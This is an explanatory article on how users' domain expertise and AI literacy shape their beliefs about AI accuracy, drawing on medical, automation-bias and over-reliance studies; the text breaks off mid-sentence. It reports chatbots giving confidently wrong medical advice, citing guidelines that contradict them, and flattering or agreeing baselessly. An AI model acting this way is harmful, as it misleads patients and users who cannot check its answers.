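# How a user's own domain expertise shapes what they believe about AI capability

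## How can knowing a field change how good an AI looks?

Domain expertise is trained knowledge of a subject, such as medicine, contract law or programming. It affects what people believe about artificial intelligence (AI) because they judge an AI system partly by the mistakes they notice, and mistakes are hard to notice in a subject they have never studied. A lay person is someone without training in the subject of the answer, so a cardiologist reading a lease is a lay person. Researchers have compared specialists and lay people on the same AI output in medicine, programming, law and writing, and the results are mixed.

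In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, the language model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, for a plan to treat cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection that mostly strikes people with advanced HIV. The reply was orderly and detailed. It covered diagnosis from spinal fluid, two weeks of treatment with two named antifungal drugs, and then some months on a third drug. It also recommended starting HIV treatment as soon as possible, within two weeks, and treating raised pressure in the skull with medicines first, draining fluid only if necessary.

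An infectious disease specialist would question those last two items. A randomised trial had found that more patients died when they started HIV drugs one to two weeks into antifungal treatment than when they waited five weeks or longer, and clinical guidelines call for lowering the pressure by removing spinal fluid. A reader without that training has no obvious reason to question any of the plan, because treating HIV promptly sounds sensible and the dangerous parts read like the rest. Schwartz and colleagues judged that the plan may look sound to non-specialists, which is plausible, but they did not test this on lay readers.

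They then gave the plan to GPT-4, a stronger model, which called it comprehensive and well-informed. Asked when HIV treatment should start, GPT-4 repeated the two-week advice and cited World Health Organization guidelines that recommend against it. It changed its answer only after the questioner brought up the trial. Expertise was useful both for spotting the error and for knowing which question would expose it. Both models are now several generations old, and their error rates are weak evidence about current systems, but a reader who knows the field and one who doesn't can still judge an answer differently when it contains a mistake.

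### Domain expertise, AI literacy and experience with a tool

AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) uses a broader definition, from Long and Magerko's 2020 framework, which also includes the ability to evaluate AI critically and to communicate and collaborate with it. Under either definition, a person can be AI literate without domain expertise. A machine-learning engineer knows that a language model can produce an invented reference in the same confident style as a real one, and would think to look up the guidelines that GPT-4 cited. The same engineer would probably miss the treatment error in the advice on spinal fluid. A physician new to chatbots might catch that error but assume the reference was real.

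Users can learn a tool's strengths and weaknesses from experience, without training in the subject or any idea how the software works. Someone who has used one drafting assistant every day for a year may know that it summarises well but muddles dates. This knowledge becomes outdated when the vendor changes the model. It also depends on domain expertise, because a user who cannot recognise errors in a subject will see a long run of apparent successes over a year of use.

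Studies do not always separate domain expertise from familiarity with AI. If doctors and patients rate a chatbot differently, the cause may be medical training, but doctors may also have used such tools more or been taught differently about them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course. For one group, the researchers put serious errors into the AI suggestions for half the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the group that saw unaltered suggestions. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much it helped, but it does show that physicians with AI training still missed some of the errors.

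*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* argues that more AI-literate students don't use AI less, but are more inclined to verify its output. That is compatible with the trial, because AI literacy comes with wanting to check an answer but not with being able to check it.

### Ratings, reliance and capability beliefs

Studies of how people judge AI measure at least three things, and a result about one often does not apply to another. A rating is a judgement of a particular answer, such as four out of five for the quality of the meningitis plan. Reliance is what the person does with the answer, such as starting the HIV drugs in the first week. A capability belief is what the person thinks an AI can do in general, such as the belief that chatbots can now handle specialist consultations.

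Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found that ratings of trust or confidence do not show whether people rely on a system well. Someone may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it but have to use it anyway. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload, so how much they rely on it does not closely follow how much they trust it.

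Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues connect these errors to the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation that Parasuraman and Riley described in 1997. Specialists can make either error. A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole over-relies on AI even if they knew enough to find the hole, and a doctor who dismisses a correct AI diagnosis under-relies on it.

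The count of these errors depends on the scoring method. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's, then could revise. Suppose a participant starts with a wrong answer, the AI gives wrong advice, and the participant's final answer is also wrong. The older scoring method counts this as over-reliance, although the advice may have changed nothing. A newer method, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves such cases out. It measures whether people who began wrong switched to correct advice, and whether people who began right kept their answer despite incorrect advice. The choice of method matters when comparing specialists with lay people, because specialists will more often begin right.

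Of the 22 experiments, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and nearly half gave participants tasks unrelated to anything they knew about. Much of what researchers know about reliance in general therefore comes from people working outside their field, which is a larger gap in this literature.

Calibration is the match between how confident a person is that an AI is right and how often it is right. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if about ninety are correct, but may still have no idea which ones are wrong. For Raees and Papangelis, appropriate reliance therefore requires more than agreeing with an accurate system, because the person has to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate system gets good results without showing that they can do this.

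### Automation bias

The study of over-reliance on machines has its roots in aviation. As computers took over work on the flight deck, Mosier, Palmer and Degani warned in *Electronic Checklists* (1992) that checklists that tracked skipped items might solve some problems and create others. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later had pilots fly scenarios where they could make errors using automated aids. They used "automation bias" to mean the errors people make when they rely on an automated cue instead of looking and thinking for themselves.

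Those errors can be omissions, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, or commissions, where a person follows the machine's directive without checking it or despite evidence against it. Schwartz and colleagues expected clinical chatbots to lead to both. Starting HIV drugs too early would be a commission error, and failing to ask about a patient's allergies because the chatbot never raised them would be an omission error. Omissions may be harder for a lay person to catch, because noticing that something is missing requires knowing what belongs in a good answer.

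*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that separates belief from behaviour unusually well. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for participants without one.

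On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Participants followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six; 23% followed it every time, and only one person never did. Yet they underestimated the aid in the same session, guessing on average that its directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. The aid still helped overall, since the group that had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the other group.

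The term has since widened. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, apply it to any tendency to over-rely on an automated system, including when other information contradicts it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the earlier research, treats automation bias and complacency as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. A narrower definition is useful here, in which automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself, or despite contrary evidence. The students in the simulator had accurate gauges to check against. A patient who follows the meningitis plan is also over-relying, but the problem may be less a failure to check than the lack of anything to check the plan against.

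### A simple model of perceived accuracy

Some arithmetic shows how differences in noticing errors could turn into different capability beliefs. It is an illustration, and the numbers for the two readers are invented. Suppose a person reads many answers from an AI, decides whether each is right or wrong, and takes the share that seemed right as the AI's accuracy. Three quantities fix the result:

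- a, the AI's true accuracy
- h, the person's error detection rate, which is the share of wrong answers they recognise as wrong
- f, the person's false alarm rate, which is the share of right answers they take to be wrong

The answers that seem right are the right ones the person accepts plus the wrong ones that slip past:

perceived accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − h)

Suppose the specialist catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 5% of right ones (h = 0.7, f = 0.05). The lay person catches 10% and wrongly rejects only 2% (h = 0.1, f = 0.02), because they rarely object at all. Both judge 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time. The specialist accepts 855 of the 900 right answers and 30 of the 100 wrong ones, and so perceives an accuracy of 88.5%. The lay person accepts 882 right answers and 90 wrong ones, and so perceives 97.2%, which is much further from the true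 90%.

With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the lay person's estimate becomes the more accurate one. Only ten of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The specialist misses three of them but rejects about 50 right answers, and so perceives an accuracy of 94.4%, more than four and a half points too low. The lay person perceives 97.9%, about one point too low.

| True accuracy of the AI | Specialist perceives | Lay person perceives |
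|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.0% | 94.8% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| 99% | 94.4% | 97.9% |

A judge underestimates the AI when the right answers they reject outnumber the wrong answers they accept, that is, when af is greater than (1 − a)(1 − h). Solving for a puts the turning point at

a = (1 − h) / (1 − h + f)

The turning point is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%, for the specialist and 0.90/0.92, or about 98%, for the lay person. A judge overestimates the AI's accuracy when its true accuracy is below the turning point and underestimates it when above. With these figures, the lay person's estimate is closer than the specialist's once true accuracy passes roughly 94.5%.

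*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and turning point to correct the scores that one AI gives to another's answers. The formula applies whether the judge is a person or a program. The paper's example judge misses 30% of wrong answers, like the specialist here, but rejects 10% of right ones instead of 5%. That difference alone lowers the turning point from 86% to 75%.

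The specialist's view is not necessarily correct, and as AI systems improve, false alarms come to matter more than missed errors. When the AI is 90% accurate, about 39% of the answers this specialist rejects are right. At 99% accuracy, about 88% are. A doctor might reject a correct answer because the guidelines changed after they trained, or because their own hospital does things differently. If the AI is very accurate, even a modest tendency to do this would largely determine the specialist's impression of it.

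The lay person is still not a good judge. Rearranging the formula gives perceived accuracy as (1 − h) + a(h − f), so h − f determines how much a person's impression changes with the AI's true accuracy. It is 0.65 for the specialist and 0.08 for the lay person. When true accuracy rises from 60% to 99%, the lay person's impression rises by only about three percentage points. Their estimate is close to the truth at 99% because they would give a similar estimate for almost any AI, including one that is wrong four times in ten. Of the ten wrong answers in the last example, the specialist still catches seven and the lay person one, which is what matters to anyone who has to act on one of those answers.

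Statisticians can estimate an AI's true accuracy from a faulty judge's verdicts by subtracting (1 − h) from perceived accuracy and dividing by (h − f), a method Lee and colleagues trace to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. It needs good estimates of both h and f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation (2026)* warns that the correction becomes unstable when the divisor is small, and the lay person's is very small. If chance moves perceived accuracy by one point, the corrected estimate moves by 12.5 points for the lay person and about 1.5 for the specialist. Polling a few lay readers and adjusting for their leniency would therefore reveal very little about the AI's true accuracy.

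### What the model leaves out

The model gives every error the same weight. In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* reported that Google's AI summaries had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Search Engine Journal, a director at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that following it could be really dangerous. In a response carried in the same article, Google disputed the reporting, said many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots, and maintained that the "vast majority" of its summaries are factual and helpful. Even if that is true, the charity could be right to be alarmed. A specialist who weighs errors by the harm they do may reasonably have a lower opinion of an AI than a count of its correct answers would support.

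Many answers also can't be judged simply right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Most lines of the meningitis plan were sound, so a reader could score the whole plan as one failure, or score it line by line and count many successes and two failures.

How accurate an AI seems also depends on how many of its answers a person checks. *The Decision to Verify (2026)* cites an experiment in which people answering medical questions with access to AI checked facts significantly less, and did worse. In the model, an unchecked answer counts as right by default. If the specialist above checks only every second answer from the 90% accurate AI, their perceived accuracy rises from 88.5% to about 94%, with no change in what they know. A busy expert who checks less can therefore end up with an opinion closer to a lay person's.

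Outside experiments, people rarely see a thousand answers or learn which were correct. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals used. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had worked with it without recognising this because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. When people have such a small sample, a single vivid error or success can affect their judgement more than much uneventful use.

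The two rates can also vary for the same person. A fluent wrong answer may be harder to catch than a clumsy one, and in a mammography experiment even very experienced radiologists missed more when a supposed AI gave them a wrong suggestion. The rates will vary within a field too. An infectious disease consultant, for example, may catch nearly every error about meningitis but far fewer about rare parasites.

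Specialists and lay people also ask an AI different questions, so they see different answers. A medical consultant might bring it cases that two colleagues couldn't solve, while a patient asks what a common drug is for. The AI may well be less accurate for the consultant, and each of them could be right about how accurate it is on the questions they ask.

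## What do people go by when they cannot check an answer?

Readers who cannot tell whether an answer is right can still notice how smoothly it reads, how long it is and how confident it sounds. They may also have heard that the system is excellent, or that it makes things up. These cues are somewhat useful when a person gives the answer, because people who don't know a subject often hesitate or say little. They are less useful with a language model, which can write a long, confident explanation of a wrong answer as easily as of a right one.

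### Fluency

Fluency is how smooth, clear and assured an answer reads, whether or not it is correct. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), a paper on AI tutors, cites 2005 work by Koriat and Bjork that found learners were strongly overconfident when the material felt fluent. The paper argues that students mistake this ease for understanding, and so give high ratings to tutors that spare them the effort they would have learned from.

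Fluent answers may also keep people from trying to check. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research in which instant, fluent answers weaken the sense of difficulty that normally makes people stop and verify, especially among novices.

### Length and tone

A language model choosing among four options gives each one a probability, and the probability of its choice is a reasonable guide to how often it is right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025) compared this internal confidence with how confident people were in the answers after reading the model's explanations. In the study, 301 people in the United States each read 40 answers and estimated how likely each one was to be correct.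 The answers came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and from GPT-4o on trivia.

The researchers used two measures. For calibration error, they sorted the ratings into bands of confidence, compared average confidence with actual accuracy in each band, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more ratings:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

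Here n_b is the number of ratings in band b and N is the total. The second measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These were the results when people read the models' ordinary explanations:

| Model and questions | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, people |
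|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, exam questions | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the exam questions, people were mostly too confident, though some of this may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers wanted the full range of model confidence, so they included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o answered only 63% of its set correctly, compared with 85% of the larger pool, so someone who knew roughly how accurate it usually was would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the poor discrimination. On trivia, people were nearly as well calibrated as the model but could still barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

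For someone who only accepts or rejects answers, discrimination equals (1 + h − f)/2, counting ties as half, where h is the error detection rate and f is the false alarm rate in the simple model of perceived accuracy. The invented specialist would score about 0.83 and the invented lay person 0.54, so these participants were much closer to the lay person.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at judging whether it was correct. Average discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

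A reader who knew the subject could still check some of the extra words. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the answer is their velocity. In one short, confident version, GPT-3.5 chose the right answer but explained that velocity is conserved in collisions, when in fact momentum is. A physics teacher would notice the error and might trust the model less on the next question, while someone who didn't know physics would see a plausible reason for a correct answer.

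Participants also responded strongly, and sensibly, to tone. They were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' discrimination between correct and incorrect answers rose to 0.65–0.69. So people can use accurate statements of doubt, but the models' default explanations gave them too few. The researchers hypothesize that this is because developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers. The models they tested are old, which matters more for the accuracy figures than for the effect of length on readers.

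People seem more suspicious of some cues than others. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 participants pairs of chatbot responses, one neutral and one manipulative. Participants readily objected to an overconfident tone or baseless agreement, but they often accepted wordiness, flattery and politeness as normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were relying on the AI and doubted their own judgement. Outside the experiment, they would have no neutral version to compare with and would probably notice less.

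### Having an answer at hand

AI advice can also change whether people try to answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in writing and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. For example, it said that Monica in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway* drives a Fiat 500, when she actually drives a Toyota Aygo.

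In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. The result was similar when the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, with people declining 35% of the questions without advice and 1% with it.

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. The advice must therefore have led some people to give up answers they knew, or could have worked out, for the model's wrong ones, as well as replacing "I don't know" with wrong guesses.

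In one of the experiments, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Those with no AI and no money at stake had an average confidence of 29.6 and an accuracy of 28%. Those with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and an accuracy of 10%. The ratings weren't probabilities, so the close match in the first group may be partly luck, but the second group was clearly far too confident.

In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Their confidence still nearly doubled with AI, from 37.7 to 73.5. But people asked for advice somewhat less often when money was at stake. In the experiment that reminded them of the stakes at every question, they asked on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Accuracy among people with AI rose by five to seven percentage points across the three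 experiments, to between 14% and 17%, still well below the accuracy of people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people readier to say "I don't know" and that access to AI would weaken this effect, but they found no sign of such weakening. With reminders, "I don't know" rose from 1–2% to 7–8% of answers among people with AI.

In the experiment with reminders and optional advice, people with AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, they lost about 36 cents over six questions, while people without AI lost about 3 cents and anyone who answered "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

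Participants had no particular reason to expect the AI to be nearly always wrong, and accepting an answer from a good system is often sensible. When the researchers tried newer models on the same questions, the models were often right about everything except Monica's car. The experiments don't show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the advice were usually correct. The researchers suggest that a fluent answer reduces how much people feel they need to know before replying, but they never compared fluent answers with clumsy ones. People may have trusted the AI for other reasons, or may just have liked having something to write down.

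### Reputation and prior expectation

Users can form an opinion of a model before they read any of its answers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, each person saw a page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw a description of a better model than the one they were about to use, a third saw a description of a worse one, and the rest saw an accurate description. They then used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

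Before using the model, people who had seen the flattering page rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen the unflattering one. For usefulness and ease of use, the two groups averaged 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5. After the three tasks, the first group had lowered its ratings and the second had raised them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Morabito and colleagues report no statistical test of the remaining gap, so it is hard to say how much of the first impression lasted.

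Each step up to a stronger model raised the work's quality score by 0.44 standard deviations, while how the model was described had no clear effect. GPT-5 did the scoring, and it agreed with human graders only modestly, though about as well as they agreed with one another.

People changed their opinion of the model according to whether it had met their expectations, and the scores their work received did not predict the change. Each participant used only one model and had no other results to compare, so they had little chance to find out how good their work was. Noise in the scores could also hide a weak relationship between scores and changes in opinion, although the scores did separate strong models from weak ones.

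Expectations also affected how much people relied on the model. In the acronym task, people who expected a better model submitted text about twice as close to the model's wording as people who expected a worse one. This reliance did no measurable harm, perhaps because a funny acronym, unlike a treatment plan, has no hidden errors for the user to miss.

### Can AI literacy replace domain expertise?

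Someone who knows that models can be fluent and wrong could, in principle, discount fluency in every subject, so AI literacy could partly substitute for domain expertise. But people can doubt an answer without knowing a better one. When the models' wording matched their internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at recognising doubtful answers, but their own final answers did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Knowing when to doubt is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or decline to answer.

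It is also unclear whether AI-literate people are better at knowing when to doubt an answer. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admissions test. They averaged about 13 correct answers, three more than an earlier sample without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four. Weaker performers on such tests tend to overestimate themselves more than stronger ones when working without AI, but this difference disappeared among the ChatGPT users. A second study of 452 people, which included a comparison group without AI and paid participants for accurate self-assessment, had similar results.

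In the first study, participants with more AI literacy were more confident in their answers and less accurate in judging how well they had done. Fernandes and colleagues measured literacy by asking people to rate their own understanding and use of AI, so the ratings may partly reflect general self-confidence. Overestimating one's own score is also not quite the same as overestimating the AI, even if much of the score came from the AI. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that knowing about AI is enough to judge its work. Despite the test's name, its problems needed no legal knowledge, so the study doesn't show whether lawyers would have judged better.

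*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. Most respondents in the researchers' polls expected the opposite. In one example, students who did worse on a test of AI knowledge were more willing to use AI for their assignments. The researchers propose that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works, particularly when it does something that appears to need human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. For tasks that don't seem to need such qualities, people with more AI literacy were more willing to use it.

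These findings are compatible with the study of admission-test problems. Tully and colleagues found that people with more AI literacy generally thought AI more capable, but were less attracted to it for other reasons. In both papers, AI literacy goes with greater confidence, either in AI or in one's own work with it. We would not expect this if learning about AI mainly made people sceptical.

Lessons in AI literacy might affect people differently from the literacy they already have. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a course in AI literacy improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which a short course did not reduce over-reliance on wrong ChatGPT recommendations. Both findings could be right, since people can use a chatbot more deliberately without getting better at recognising its errors.

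None of the main studies here tested how much participants knew about the subject of the answers:

| Study | Domain expertise | AI literacy or familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Self-rated by topic; no clear effect | None reported |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Not measured | None reported |
| Morabito and colleagues | Not measured | Chatbot use and comfort, self-rated; no clear effect |
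| Fernandes and colleagues | Not measured; the problems needed no law | Self-rated; higher literacy went with more confidence and less accurate self-assessment |
| Tully and colleagues | Not measured | Tested in most studies; lower literacy usually went with more willingness to use AI |

Steyvers and colleagues came closest to testing whether expertise helps, by asking people what share of similar questions they expected to get right in each topic. With GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half right scored 0.60 for discrimination and the others scored 0.58, a difference that could easily be chance. This is weak evidence against a benefit from expertise, because the cutoff was low. The questions had four options, so guessing alone would get a quarter of them right, and someone who expects to get just over half of high-school physics questions right is not an expert in physics.

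## Do patients and doctors see the same medical answer differently?

Medical researchers have compared lay people with doctors more directly than the studies of fluency and reputation did. In the largest comparison, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 lay people, 320 medical students and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin disease from photographs, with and without help from an AI. Nature Medicine published the work in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for that version.

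### How explanations affected lay people

The lay participants had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. They first took a short lesson on warning signs, such as asymmetry, an irregular border and several colours, and answered some practice questions. Each person then judged 12 photographs. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was always right about ten and wrong about two, which was close to its real accuracy.

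The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight conditions. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and how confident it was. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. Within each of these four groups, some people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start.

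Lay people got 69.7% of the photographs right without the AI and 75.8% with it. Most of the improvement came from harmless moles, which people became less likely to mistake for cancer. Their accuracy on melanomas barely changed. The table shows how each kind of help changed accuracy, in percentage points:

| Help from the AI | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
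| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted a further 6.5 when it was wrong. They still raised accuracy overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, explanations would stop improving their average accuracy once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time (6.5 / 11.3). Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, although missing a melanoma is much worse than seeing a doctor about a harmless mole.

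The extra gain and the extra loss are statistically significant only when taken together, with a combined effect of 11.3 points (95% confidence interval from 1 to about 22). So written explanations probably make lay people follow an AI more closely, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The quality of the explanation seemed to matter little. Three dermatologists rated the written explanations, heat maps and similar photographs. When the AI was right, lay people gained more from poor written explanations than from poor heat maps or poorly matched photographs. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

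One of the photographs showed a harmless but irregular mole that the AI called melanoma. GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by pointing out that one half of the mole didn't match the other. The participants had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign, so this would have sounded like a good reason. A dermatologist would know that some benign moles are asymmetrical too.

The researchers gave GPT-4V the AI's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason briefly, list only the signs it was certain of and add nothing else. These instructions gave it no chance to object to the diagnosis and, the researchers acknowledge, may have made it sound more confident. A chatbot that could disagree, or say that the photograph was unclear, might mislead people less.

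### Physicians and medical students

The physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases, mainly eczema, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma, and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time on average. This overstates its accuracy, because the researchers had again selected the photographs. In testing, its balanced accuracy on the four main diseases was only 48%.

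The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 points with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by about two points at most, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted its errors.

This result is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. The physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so they couldn't lose more than 11.5 points, while the lay participants started near 70%. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have left the score unchanged. These were primary care physicians, not dermatologists, so many of the cases were outside their expertise.

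The physicians also made limited use of good advice. Copying the AI every time would have given them the right answer in about 79% of cases, but their first choices were right in only about 33%. The correct disease was among their three choices in about 60% of cases, so many of them may have listed the AI's suggestion below their own. Doctors often keep several possibilities open, and these physicians could not have known how accurate the AI would be. Still, they probably lost more correct answers through under-reliance than through over-reliance. Lay people would also have gained from copying the AI, but less, since their accuracy was already 76% and the AI's was 83%.

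Written explanations helped physicians least. They raised accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis alone, though this difference could be chance.

The medical students did the same task as the physicians, so comparing these two groups is a better test of experience. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was also right. After adjustment for other characteristics, students were about seven percentage points more likely than physicians to be deferential. People with less expertise in skin disease were also more likely to be deferential. The results show that students followed the AI more than physicians did, but not whether students fell between lay people and physicians, because the lay participants did a different, two-choice task.

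This measure of deference partly reflects skill. A physician who ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly would still get two cases wrong about 78% of the time (0.885²), and would then count as deferential if the AI had been wrong about both. The same problem affects another finding. Zewe's article for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the people who deferred most were the worst at the task on their own. They may well have relied on the AI because they needed it, but weak performers would look more deferential on this measure even if they hadn't relied on it.

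### Testing an explanation or treating it as evidence

In Zewe's article, Xu proposes that the difference arises because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's explanation against their training, while lay people may have no diagnosis in mind and use the explanation to form one.

If the explanation mentions an irregular border, a physician who has seen many can consider what else might cause one and whether it changes the diagnosis. A lay person can only look at the photograph again. Xu and colleagues suggest that this second look may not be independent, because the words can lead someone to see an ambiguous edge as irregular. The person would then feel they had checked the explanation, even though it had influenced what they saw. A heat map or a set of similar photographs leaves more interpretation to the viewer, which may be why neither was as persuasive.

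Consistent with this account, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they had written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). The explanations may have given them something to test, even if they didn't lead to more correct diagnoses.

But nobody observed how participants used the explanations, and physicians may have been more sceptical of anything an AI wrote. An experiment could test this by putting medical errors into some explanations. Physicians who check the explanations should reject the flawed ones more often, while physicians who are sceptical of AI in general would reject sound and flawed ones alike.

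### Seeing the AI's answer first

People who answered first could revise their diagnosis after seeing the AI's. People who saw the AI's diagnosis from the start answered, then reconsidered with the AI's output hidden. For both lay people and physicians, final accuracy was about the same in either order.

People may have deferred more when the AI's diagnosis came first. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher in that order, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those who read written explanations. The 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so this increase amounts to three or four physicians.

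*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes the order as almost as important as who was judging, but the data are too thin to support that. People may think more independently if they answer first, and Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians do this, but this experiment doesn't show that answering first makes people more accurate.

### Rating answers from doctors and AI

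In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked lay people to rate answers to real patients' questions. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and generated other replies with GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT and very weak by current standards. Four physicians classified 56% of the AI replies as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

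About 300 people took part in three online experiments, roughly 100 in each. Everyone read ten questions with answers from a pool of 90, which had equal numbers of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate ones. In one experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, as they would have been by tossing a coin. In another, they rated the answers without knowing the source:

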